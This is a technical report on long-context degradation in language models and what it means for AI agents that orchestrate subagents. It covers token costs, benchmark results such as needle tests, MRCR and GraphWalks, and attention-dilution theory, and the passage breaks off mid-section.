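# Long-context degradation and the size of project one AI planner can hold together

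## What an orchestrating agent has to keep in view

Long-context degradation is the decline in a language model's performance as its input grows. A model that reliably finds a fact in ten pages may miss the same fact in a thousand, and it also gets worse at combining facts and at staying consistent with its own earlier decisions. Developers have raised the amount of text a model can accept to about a million tokens (units of text, most of them shorter than a word), but the decline often begins well before that limit. This is a serious problem for AI agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop to carry out a task, because the text they work from grows with every step. An agent that manages other agents also has to know how all their work fits together.

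### Tokens, windows and the agent loop

A token can be a single character, a whole word or part of a word, and the model represents each one as an integer index into a fixed vocabulary. Google's *Understand and count tokens* says that for Gemini models, a token is about four characters and 100 tokens are 60 to 80 English words.

The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take into account in one call, including its own output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with room for 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output. By Google's ratio, a million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 words. The user's own material shares the window with other content. Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *Context windows*, counts the standing instructions, tool descriptions, all earlier messages and tool results, and the model's reasoning and answer.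 On recent Claude models, reasoning from earlier turns also stays in the window by default.

An agent's context window fills because each tool call adds to the prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A harness, the software that runs the model's tools and decides what enters its context, sends the model a prompt. The model either answers the user or asks for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it asks for a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. This can take hundreds of calls before the model produces a final answer. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness resends the whole history each time. OpenAI offers a way to refer back to an earlier response instead of resending it, which saves network traffic, but the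 model still has to take the same history into account.

Eisele (2026), in *More Context, More Cost?*, works through the arithmetic. Suppose an agent makes twenty requests, the first with 10,000 tokens of input and each later one with 10,000 more than the last. The twentieth request contains 200,000 tokens. The total that the model has processed is much larger:

10,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 10,000 × 210 = 2,100,000 tokens.

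At $2 per million input tokens, that comes to $4.20, before any charge for output. The latest prompt grows in proportion to the number of requests, but the total grows roughly with the square of that number, so forty requests on the same pattern would end with a prompt of 400,000 tokens and a total of 8.2 million. Providers reduce the bill by caching, or reusing the computation for the part of the prompt that has not changed. With caching, Bolin notes, the cost of running the model grows linearly. But cached tokens still occupy the window, as Anthropic points out. To shorten the history, the harness has to discard something, usually by compaction, which replaces the history with a summary.

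### One project and its parts

The other way to keep a context short is to give some of the work to another agent. An orchestrator splits a project, assigns the parts to subagents and integrates the results. Each subagent works in its own context and reports back. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens on exploration and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, so the files it read and the approaches that failed stay out of the orchestrator's context. Anthropic now recommends this arrangement to customers to save money. The Decoder reports that when Claude Fable 5 plans and delegates to workers running the smaller Sonnet 5, the team reaches 96 percent of Fable 5's performance on BrowseComp, a test of web research, at 46 percent of the cost.

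Take an online shop, about a month's work for one programmer. The orchestrator gives the checkout to one subagent and the panel for managing stock to another. Both report that their part is finished and passes its tests. To join the parts correctly, the orchestrator needs the project state, which is whatever an agent must know to make the next correct decision. For the shop it would include:

- the goal, including details that are easy to lose, such as that customers must be able to buy without opening an account;
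- the constraints, such as a rule that card numbers never enter the shop's own database;
- the decisions so far and the reasons for them: an item comes off the stock count when the customer pays, because abandoned baskets would otherwise make the shop look empty;
- the open work, for example that nobody has written refunds yet, and refunds have to put items back into stock;
- the connections between parts: the checkout calls the stock code, and has to cope with the reply that nothing is left.

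Suppose the subagent on the stock panel wrote code that lowers the count when an item goes into a basket, while the checkout lowers it at payment. Each part works by itself, but together they take two items off the count for every one sold. Neither subagent can spot the mistake, because neither has read the other's code. The orchestrator can spot it only if the decision about payment is still in its context and it connects that decision with two reports that may have arrived many thousands of tokens apart.

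*The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a real session with the same structure. Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to rework part of an existing program, with one orchestrator and four subagents. Three of the subagents ran side by side and took about twelve, seven and five and a half minutes, so the wait was about twelve minutes instead of roughly twenty-five. The orchestrator then suggested checking on the others. The status check returned a subagent's full raw transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, and a second check did the same. Garg paid for those tokens, but the lasting problem was that the transcripts stayed in the orchestrator's context and were sent with every later call.

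Garg argues that the orchestrator is the only part of such a system that accumulates understanding over a long session: why someone made a design decision, which constraints the architecture imposes, and which trade-offs the user and the agent have already discussed. Its context is therefore the worst place to put clutter. The orchestrator also split the work badly. Two subagents worked in the same area of the code, and each had to learn the same architecture and testing conventions from scratch. Another subagent ran a command that temporarily shelves uncommitted changes across the whole project while others were still writing files, though nothing broke. Garg had no token counts for individual calls, and the orchestrator itself made the judgement that the status checks used more tokens than the duplicated work. The episode therefore shows how the damage happens, but not how large or common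 it is.

### The name "context rot"

Very long context windows are recent. The programmer Simon Willison recorded on his weblog Google's limited preview of a million-token window for Gemini 1.5 in February 2024. OpenAI followed with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and Anthropic with a test version for Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025, at a higher price for prompts above 200,000 tokens. Anthropic dropped the surcharge for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026. By mid-2026 a million tokens was the default on most of its larger models, and windows of that size can fairly be called ordinary from about then.

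Users had been complaining for some time that they could not use the whole context window. In January 2025 Paul Gauthier, the developer of the coding tool aider, wrote that every model seemed to get confused beyond about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens, and stopped following its standing instructions or failed to find and copy code correctly. The term "context rot" came that June from Workaccount2, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, whom Willison (2025) credited with coining it. The commenter wrote that output quality falls off rapidly as context grows, "especially if it grows with lots of distractions and dead ends", and that with Gemini 2.5 the rot appeared at around 100,000 tokens even when the context was good. The commenter's workaround was to have the model write a summary at intervals and start a fresh instance from it.

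That comment conflates two problems, length and clutter. Anthropic's documentation uses "context rot" for the fall in accuracy and recall as the token count grows. The rest of the argument depends on the strict sense, which is the fall in a model's performance as its context grows while the task stays the same. The difference matters for an orchestrator because better filtering would have kept Garg's transcripts out, but it doesn't help when the context is full of decisions and connections the orchestrator needs.

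A model's usable context is the length up to which it stays above a given accuracy on a given kind of task, as opposed to the window its developer advertises. Anthropic describes the decline in performance as a gradient rather than a cliff, so no single figure for usable context holds across all tasks. An orchestrator that can tolerate one missed connection in ten has more usable context than one that can tolerate only one in a thousand.

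### What might set the limit

Assessments of the risks from autonomous AI often start from how long a task one agent can finish. The evaluation group METR measures this as a time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes at a set success rate, usually 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task as a coherent unit of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. By that definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. METR (2026) adds that all the tasks in its suite are self-contained, whereas most work that takes humans months requires collaboration. The time horizon therefore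 describes one agent on one connected piece of work and doesn't measure what a team of agents could do.

A team of agents might do much more than a single agent. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, argued that even the projects that take humans longest, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, can almost always be broken into subtasks that don't require the full context. Ajeya Cotra of METR made a similar case in more detail in a March 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before. A day's work, such as building a simple browser game, divides badly because the game logic and the graphics depend on each other. A month's work divides fairly well, and work that takes several people years should nearly always be divided. If the same holds for AI, many short-lived agents could substitute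 for one long-running agent, and a single agent's time horizon would understate the size of project that AI can complete.

But the orchestrator has to divide the project and put the results back together. Cotra expects that the scheme "probably won't fully work", and guesses that splitting a six-month project precisely enough for workers with no wider understanding to carry it out might itself be a two-month task. The orchestrator would then have a long task that is itself hard to split.

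If the model and harness stay the same while the project grows, the orchestrator will at some size begin to divide the work badly or accept parts that do not fit together. What has it run out of at that point?

Usable context may limit the size of project one orchestrator can manage. Subagents keep the details of their work out of the orchestrator's context, but decisions and connections still accumulate there as the project grows, until the orchestrator starts to overlook some of them. If so, a model that gets a decision wrong as orchestrator would get it right when given only the relevant facts in a short prompt, and longer usable context would directly allow larger projects.

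An orchestrator's skill at long tasks may limit it before context length does. It could have every relevant fact in a short, clean prompt and still divide the work poorly, or fail to see what an early decision implies for a later one. A larger context window would do little to prevent such failures. Ngo expected language models to find coherence over time hard, partly because longer episodes differ more from their training. Long tasks also produce long contexts, so it is hard to tell whether an agent failed from lack of skill or from context degradation.

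The orchestrator may also never need to hold the whole project in its context. Project state can be kept in a shared record outside any model's context, such as files, a database, a dependency graph or a code repository, and an agent looks up only the entries that bear on its next decision. Automatic checks then catch many of the errors that memory would have prevented. For example, a test that buys one item from the finished shop and counts the stock will expose the double subtraction even if no agent remembers the rule about payment. Cotra thinks this could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because AI agents are cheap and patient enough to document far more than human teams do. But Cotra also thinks people on well-documented projects still benefit from an intuitive grasp of the bigger picture that the tickets do not fully capture. The same doubt applies to the checks,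 since whoever writes the stock test must first notice that the checkout and the panel change the same number.

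## How finding and combining facts gets worse as the input grows

The simplest way to measure context rot is to ask a model a question about a long text, then ask the same question with more text around the answer. The model has no tools and takes no notes, so its score reflects how well it handles the whole text at once. Agent tests such as LOCA-bench, in which the text builds up from the agent's own work, add other difficulties. The size of the decline depends heavily on the question. The strongest models of mid-2026 made few mistakes when naming every item in a million-token list that linked directly to a given item, but they were considerably less accurate when they had to follow the links further.

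### One planted fact

In 2023 the developer Greg Kamradt published a test called needle in a haystack. The tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long text on other subjects and asks a question that only the needle answers. Kamradt used essays by the investor Paul Graham as the haystack. The tester varies the length of the haystack and the position of the needle to find where a model starts to miss it. According to Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), leading models had near-perfect scores by 2025, and many people took this to mean that developers had mostly solved the problem of long inputs.

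The test is easy partly because the needle usually shares words with the question, so a model can find it by matching them. NoLiMa, a benchmark published in 2025, removes this overlap. One of its questions is "Which character has been to Helsinki?" and the needle reads "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum." The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki and infer that Yuki has been there. Scores on NoLiMa drop significantly as the text grows. Chroma objects that 72.4 percent of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs require outside knowledge, so a low score could come from missing knowledge as well as from poor search. That seems to be a fair objection to the level of the scores, but less so to their decline with length, because a model that answers correctly in a short text evidently knows where the museum is.

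Chroma makes retrieval software for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts are unreliable, though it published the code for its experiments. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and members of the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 families. Its researchers used two haystacks, one made of Graham's essays and the other of research papers. For each haystack, they wrote a question and eight needles that answered it, some worded more closely to the question than others. They measured closeness with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text means. They placed each needle at 11 positions in haystacks of eight lengths, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

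At short lengths, the models did well even with the distantly worded needles. As the haystack grew, their accuracy fell sooner on those needles than on the closely worded ones. The question and the needle stayed the same at every length, so the added text must have caused the decline. The needle's position made no notable difference.

An orchestrator will often need to find information worded very differently from whatever prompts the search. In the online shop, a subagent's report that its panel now reserves items in baskets shares few words with the decision to reduce stock at payment, and the report contains no cue to look back for that decision.

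### Look-alikes, filler and copying

Chroma then added distractors, which are sentences on the same subject as the needle that don't answer the question. The question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" and the needle's answer was to write every week. The four distractors gave the best advice from a college professor, the worst advice from the college classmate, the best advice from a high school classmate, and advice from the college classmate that the writer had once thought best but no longer did. One distractor lowered the scores, four lowered them further, and the drop grew as the text got longer.

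When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. An orchestrator that admits it can't find a decision can look it up, but one that confidently recalls the wrong decision will write it into the next subagent's instructions. The advice that the writer had since dropped is also similar to the old decisions, since replaced, that every long project produces.

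The type of filler matters as well as its length. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the haystack than when it left the essays intact. The researchers had expected a needle to stand out more in coherent prose, and they offer no definite explanation for the opposite result. In Latent List, a 2024 test by Google researchers, a model carries out a fixed number of operations on a Python list while the tester pads the text. Padding it with operations that cancel each other out hurt performance more than padding it with print statements. A project's history may therefore be among the more harmful kinds of filler, because it is mostly coherent and full of changes that later changes undo.

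Chroma's repeated-words task tests whether a model can copy a text exactly, with no search required. The text repeats one word, such as "apple", with a variant such as "apples" in one place, and runs from 25 to 10,000 words. The score is based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the copy into the original, scaled by length. Every model got worse as the text grew. Some stopped early, and others kept repeating the word until they reached their output limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro began to produce unrelated text at around 500 to 750 words, and Qwen3-8B, in a 5,000-word trial, wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach. Models put the odd word in the right place most often when it came near the beginning.

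These copying results show that models can fail on long inputs even when the task is easy. They are limited evidence, though, because the output grows along with the input, so the task measures long writing as much as long reading. Chroma also switched the models' reasoning off or set it to the minimum.

### Picking one of eight near-identical items

Chroma's distractors each differ from the needle in some detail of meaning, but in multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) the model can identify the right item only by its place in the sequence. Google researchers introduced the test in 2024, and OpenAI publishes MRCR v2, the version that laboratories now report. The model receives a long conversation in which a user has made the same request several times, for example for a poem on one topic, and has got a different poem each time. It must then reproduce one of them, specified by number,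 such as the second or the fourth. The score is the mean match ratio, which measures how closely the reproduction matches the right text, averaged over all problems. The hardest version has eight matching items, and *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) describes it as the standard at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the document reporting the tests Anthropic ran on the model) gives results for two reasoning settings. With up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.6 scored 91.9 percent in the 256,000-token group and 78.3 percent in the million-token group. At maximum effort, where the model decides how much to reason, it scored 93.0 and 76.0 percent. Other publications often quote the 76 percent figure, which is correct but is the lower of the two million-token scores. Between the same groups, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 45.4 to 24.5 percent and Gemini 3 Flash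 from 58.5 to 32.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 10.8 to 18.5 percent, but it was already failing at the shorter length, so its scores show little about the effect of length.

Opus 4.7, the next model in the series, did much worse. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, reports that it scored 59.2 percent at 256,000 tokens, against 79.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and that it also scored below Opus 4.6 at a million. Secondary reports put the million-token score at about 32 percent, which would be less than half that of Opus 4.6. Thezvi's understanding is that Opus 4.6 got its scores with a very large reasoning budget, which Opus 4.7 doesn't support. If so, Opus 4.6 handled long inputs well partly because it reasoned at length about each question, and it would have done worse with a smaller budget.

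Comparisons between publishers are less reliable still, and there are several reasons for this:

- Reasoning settings differ. OpenAI's own figures come from its "xhigh" setting, as *Long Context Benchmarks* points out, while Anthropic reports a 64,000-token budget and maximum effort.
- Different people run the tests. For GPT-5.2 at 256,000 tokens, the independent site Context Arena measured 63.9 percent and OpenAI reported 70.0 percent. Anthropic printed both numbers in the same cell of its table.
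- The labels cover wide ranges. "256K" means any prompt from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, and "1M" means 524,000 to 1,024,000.
- A token is not a fixed amount of text. Anthropic changed the way Opus 4.7 divides text, so the same input can come to as much as 1.35 times as many tokens as before. A million tokens for Opus 4.7 may hold only what Opus 4.6 would have counted as 740,000.

These differences could account for an entire gap of five or six points between two companies' models. The gap between 91.9 and 59.2 percent is too large to come entirely from them, although the change in reasoning budget may account for much of it.

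### Following links through a graph

Unlike MRCR, OpenAI's GraphWalks (2025) has no single passage that contains the answer. The tester fills the context with a directed graph, a list of points and one-way links between them. The points have random strings of digits and letters for names, so the model can't guess a link from its meaning. In one kind of question, "parents", the model has to name every point that links directly to a given one. In the other, "breadth-first search", it has to name all the points exactly N links from a starting point, which means finding the links from that point, then the links from each of the points they lead to, and so on.

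The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that the model gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the right answer has ten points and the model names eight, six of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6, and its F1 is about 0.67. Because F1 gives credit for partly correct answers, a model can have an F1 of 80 percent and still give few completely correct answers.

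The scores below are F1 percentages from Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5 (*System Card*, June 2026). They are among the most recent published scores broken down by input length. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted.

| Model | Search, 256K | Search, 1M | Parents, 256K | Parents, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.1 | 16.3 | 95.4 | 48.6 |
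| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.9 | 40.3 | 93.6 | 56.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 99.3 | 83.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.7 | 74.3 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 99.96 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 | 90.1 | 58.5 |

Every model in the table did worse at a million tokens than at 256,000, and in the best models the loss was larger on the search task than on the parents task. Opus 4.6, released early in 2026, scored 16.3 percent on the million-token search, and by June Mythos 5 scored 79.4 percent. Over the same period, the loss between the two lengths shrank from 45 points to about 12. Scores from early 2026 are therefore a poor guide to the usable context of current AI models.

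Opus 4.7 did clearly better than Opus 4.6 on the million-token search and clearly worse on MRCR, so neither model has the longer usable context overall.

Chroma argues that GraphWalks makes it hard to separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty, because a longer input is a larger graph, which takes more work to search. The longest problems also exceed the million-token limit of Anthropic's public service, so outsiders can't use it to reproduce those results. Anthropic changed the scoring because the right answer to many of the problems is that no points qualify, and the published formula gave a model zero for saying so. It also reworded the question, since some models took "depth N" to mean up to N links away. The GPT-5.5 scores come from OpenAI, and if it kept the published formula, they are too low for a fair comparison.

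A larger problem is that the label "BFS 1M" has covered different test sets. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 gave that model 38.7 percent at maximum effort, while the table above gives it 16.3. The earlier test set contained 100 problems of 256,000 tokens and 100 of about a million, and 38.7 is exactly the average of the model's scores at the two lengths, 61.1 and 16.3. Anthropic began reporting the two lengths separately only with Opus 4.8. A reader who compared the old 38.7 with the new 40.3 for Opus 4.7 would conclude that almost nothing had changed between the two models, when the like-for-like score had more than doubled.

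The only test in the long-context section of Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 is ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled file and documentation. ProgramBench is closer to real work than GraphWalks and MRCR, which the section omits, but the agent's context fills up as it works, so the result doesn't show how accuracy changes with length.

### Questions about the whole text

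Some questions, such as "How many different users reported an error?", depend on the whole text rather than on a single passage. The benchmark Oolong (2025) consists of such questions. To answer them, a model has to judge many small pieces of text and then report a count or a comparison over all of them.

Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, explain how counting differs from finding. A model may identify every error record in a log and still get the number of users who reported errors wrong, because a user who reported three errors should count once, so the model has to remember who has already appeared. The paper reports that models become increasingly unreliable at this as the context grows, even when they are good at spotting the relevant records.

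Their remedy gives an idea of how much of the failure comes from counting. As the model reads, a small program alongside it keeps a tally in a fixed two kilobytes of memory. A formula turns each user's name into what looks like a random number. Part of that number picks one of 2,048 slots, another part gives a rank, and each slot keeps the highest rank it has received. The same user always produces the same slot and rank, so repeats change nothing. High ranks are rare, so the program can use the ranks to estimate how many different users there were. On a million records, the estimate was off by 1.6 percent on average.

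Song and colleagues then gave the tally to two open models, one from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, and asked questions that depended on it. On 174 matched questions, accuracy was 63.2 points higher for Qwen and 56.3 points higher for Gemma than when they read the full text, so their full-text scores can't have been above about 37 and 44 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step hardly helped, leaving gaps of 60.9 and 63.2 points. Given exact totals, Gemma answered every question correctly in a larger set of 3,969. On 1,200 questions from Oolong, the tally brought Qwen to 91.1 percent and Gemma to 99.3 percent. Both models could therefore reason well from totals that they couldn't work out by reading the text.

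Delegation doesn't automatically solve this. If three subagents each read a third of the log and report how many users they saw, an orchestrator that adds the numbers will count some users two or three times. Each subagent has to return something the orchestrator can merge without double-counting. The tallies can be merged this way. Song and colleagues built them from as many as 256 separate segments and got exactly the same result as from a single pass.

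A whole-text question can be hard for reasons other than counting. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) keeps its synthetic texts at about 128,000 tokens and changes the question. Each text is a long list of random made-up words, and the model has to find five consecutive words that meet a condition. In the simplest version, each word has to meet the condition separately, for example by containing certain letters. In a harder version, the five words have to be in alphabetical order, so the model must compare neighbours. The test can also include eight decoys, each an ordered run with one pair of words swapped. The question can also ask for all the runs that qualify instead of any one of them. Only one run qualifies, so the right answer is the same, but the model has to rule out the rest of the text.

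The tested models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6. The closed models did quite well on several of the simple versions, but scores fell sharply as the questions got harder. Most models were much less accurate when asked for all the runs, though Opus 4.6 improved. The texts had not become longer, so the extra difficulty must have come from the question. This is a reason not to quote any single length as the point where a model stops working.

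The limit on output may exaggerate the failures. Jain and Velingker limited most runs to 16,000 tokens of output, including reasoning, on a task where a careful reader might check a very long list word by word. A model that runs out of tokens can easily appear to lack ability. When Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, raised Qwen3-8B's limit from eight tokens per answer to 1,024 on a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 0.08 percent to 93.18 percent. A limit of 16,000 tokens is far more generous, but checking so much text may use all of it.

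### When there is nothing left to find

Longer tests are usually harder too, which could explain most of the decline. Chroma tried to separate the two effects by asking models 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. Models answered once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Reasoning improved both scores but didn't close the gap. Claude models had the widest gap, largely because they declined to answer. For example, one question asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not include the dates, although it did.

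The same comparison would show whether an orchestrator's mistake comes from context length or from lack of skill. But it wouldn't show how much of the harm from a long history comes from trouble finding the relevant parts, and how much comes from reasoning about them with 113,000 other tokens present. If finding them is the whole problem, a good search tool would solve it.

To separate the effect of length from failures of retrieval, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested five open and closed models on mathematics, question answering and coding, in cases where the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly. Performance still fell by between 13.9 and 85 percent as the input grew, at lengths well within what the developers advertise. It also fell when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with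 whitespace, and when they masked the irrelevant tokens so that the model could attend only to the relevant ones. The drop was similar when they put all the evidence directly before the question.

The masking result is the most surprising of these. The model can't take masked tokens into account, so they can't distract it. The degradation must come from something else about a long input, probably something inside the model. Tidying an orchestrator's context is therefore not enough unless the context also gets shorter. For example, replacing Garg's raw transcripts with an equal length of blank space would have helped little.

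Du and colleagues suggest having the model recite the evidence it has found before solving the problem. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, this improved OpenAI's GPT-4o by up to 4 percent from an already strong baseline, a small gain next to the drops they report. Their work dates from 2025, and the shrinking losses on GraphWalks suggest that newer models degrade less as inputs grow. Neither result shows whether the effect has disappeared or now appears only at longer inputs.

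### A usable context for each kind of task

More recently, Verma compared different kinds of task by running Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on inputs of up to 28,000 tokens, with 30 trials at each length. In the retrieval task, the model had to reproduce four planted strings. In the aggregation task, it had to name the most common words in the text. The variable-tracking task had six dependent steps scattered through the text. One line gave a variable a value, a much later line passed that value to another variable, and so on, and the model had to work out where the value ended up.

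| Input length in tokens | Retrieval | Aggregation | Variable tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 16,000 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| 28,000 | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

This model was already failing more than two thirds of the tracking problems at 16,000 tokens, though it would have passed a test of retrieval alone at 28,000.

Verma calls usable context "effective context" and reports it as the longest tested length at which the model still meets the threshold. Testing only a few lengths can only place the limit within a range. At a threshold of 85 percent, Qwen3-8B has a usable context of at least 28,000 tokens for retrieval and aggregation, and somewhere between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens for variable tracking. At a threshold of 95 percent, the limit for aggregation is between 16,000 and 28,000 tokens, although the drop from 29 correct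 answers to 27 could easily be chance.

By the same definition, if 90 percent F1 is good enough, the much stronger Mythos 5 has a usable context on GraphWalks of at least a million tokens for questions about a node's parents, and between 256,000 and a million for breadth-first search. Both kinds of question use the same kind of text and differ only in the number of steps.

Usable context also varies between models in ways that are hard to predict. Two larger models from the same family, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, tracked the variables correctly in all 30 trials at every length up to 28,000 tokens, and so did the newer Qwen3.5-9B. The small model's collapse at 16,000 tokens is therefore not a general limit on variable tracking. The order of failure seems to carry over between models, with multi-step tasks failing first, but only a few tests support this.

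Flawed design and small samples can make these tests misleading. Verma had to throw out an early retrieval test in which Qwen3-8B found all of four needles 25 percent of the time but all of eight needles 85 percent of the time. More needles should not make the task easier, but the program that placed them had put more of the eight near the end of the text, where the model found them more easily. A model that gets all of 30 trials right could still have a true failure rate of nearly 10 percent. Showing that an orchestrator misses no more than one connection in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials without a mistake, and none of the tests described here comes close to that for any one model at any one length.

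An orchestrator has to do all of these kinds of task. Looking up a known decision, such as the online shop's rule about card numbers, is retrieval, and a late-2026 model should manage that across most of its window. Telling the current version of a decision from three earlier ones is closer to MRCR. Finding every part of the shop that calls the stock code is like a "parents" question, and finding what else will break if that code changes takes a breadth-first search. Working out how many items are in stock after a basket, a payment and a refund is variable tracking. Checking that no two parts change the same number involves the whole project, like Jain and Velingker's task of finding all the runs that qualify.

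An orchestrator's particular work, dividing a project and joining the parts, is mostly of these last kinds. Its usable context is therefore likely to be considerably shorter for that work than for looking things up, and a high score on a needle test is very weak evidence of how long it is. The difference is hard to estimate. The points in GraphWalks have meaningless names, while the parts of a real project have names and purposes that help a model keep them apart. But the connections in a real project are rarely written down as neatly as a list of links.

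Another fair objection is that these tests are a poor guide to agents. An agent with tools would normally search a graph, count users or copy a word ten thousand times by writing a few lines of code, which can do these tasks without error, instead of relying on its reading. The objection is strongest where the project's connections already exist in a form that a program can process, such as calls between pieces of code. It is weaker for the reasons behind a decision, or for a customer's requirement that nobody has turned into a test, because a model still has to hold these in its context and connect them itself.

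## Why length hurts: what may be going on inside the model

Researchers do not agree on why a model answers the same question worse when the text around the evidence grows, and the possible causes lead to different advice. If the cause is the number of tokens, an orchestrator has to keep its context short, even if that means leaving out decisions it may need. If the cause is similar passages, the orchestrator can keep a long record as long as the entries don't resemble or contradict one another. Other possible causes lie in how developers train and build their models, and later models may not share them.

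### How attention works

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises that list in a stack of layers. Attention is the operation that adds information from earlier tokens to a token's list. For every token, the model computes three more lists of numbers. The query encodes what information would be useful at this point in the text, the key encodes what information the token can provide, and the value carries that information. The model compares a query with a key by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. A high total, or score, means a good match.

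The model then turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

weight of token i = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over all the tokens).

The weights add up to one, and the token receives the weighted average of all the values. Each layer does this in many parallel "heads", each with its own learned way of computing queries and keys. In the online shop, the decision to reduce stock at payment can influence the orchestrator's next step only if some head gives that decision enough weight.

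### Attention spread over more tokens

Because the weights add up to one, every token added to the context takes a share from the others, however irrelevant it is. Researchers call this dilution. Suppose that one relevant token scores m points above N other tokens, which all score the same. Its weight is

e^m / (e^m + N).

A lead of ten points is plenty among a thousand tokens and almost useless among a million.

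| Other tokens (N) | Weight with a lead of 10 | Lead needed for a weight of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 12.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 14.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 16.8 |

Each tenfold increase in N raises the required lead by about 2.3 points. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, to guarantee the relevant token a fixed weight in the worst case, its lead has to grow with the logarithm of the context length.

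Other assumptions about the irrelevant tokens give other growth rates. The best of many distractors is likely to score higher than the best of a few, so Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, conclude that the lead must grow at least as fast as the square root of the logarithm of N, where N counts only the distractors that really compete. Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, model the keys as random points on a sphere and find that attention must sharpen as a power of the context length, with a smaller power the more dimensions the keys have. Going from a thousand tokens to a million would multiply the required sharpness by about 1.4 under the square-root law, by 2 under the logarithmic law, and by 4 under the power law if the keys vary in ten dimensions.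 Bruno and colleagues attribute the differences to the geometry of the competing scores and see no contradiction between the theories.

None of these laws gives the length at which a real model fails. The toy case has one head and one layer, while a real model has many heads, and one of them may single out the relevant token even when the rest do not. Later layers can also build on what earlier layers pick out. Most importantly, a model learns its margins in training, so the lead isn't fixed at ten points.

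*Long Context, Less Focus* (Gu, 2026) proves that the total attention weight on a fixed set of relevant tokens shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the context length n grows, and presents this as an inherent limitation of softmax attention. The theorem is limited because its proof assumes one attention head and scores that follow the same distributions at every length. Gu also tested models on questions about users' preferences and private data, and accuracy fell as contexts grew from 1,000 to 256,000 tokens. Gu did not measure attention inside those models, so diluted attention is only a possible explanation for the drop.

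Bansal and colleagues measured how a model's attention to the relevant text changes as the context grows. They put a one-line bug into the code of a large open-source project and asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to find and fix it. As they increased the surrounding code from 512 to 10,000 tokens, attention on the bug fell from 0.64 to 0.12 and accuracy fell from 50 to 10 percent. In a similar test on bank records, attention fell from 0.46 to 0.04 and accuracy from 36 to 1 percent. But the added code and transactions resembled the target, so the experiment can't separate dilution by the amount of text from interference by similar text.

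### Interference from similar text

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) varied the number of tokens and their content separately. Each text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a request for the river's code. The rest was either neutral material (random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence) or more sentences of the same form, with nouns drawn at random from a list of 51. Some of these sentences therefore gave the river a different code.

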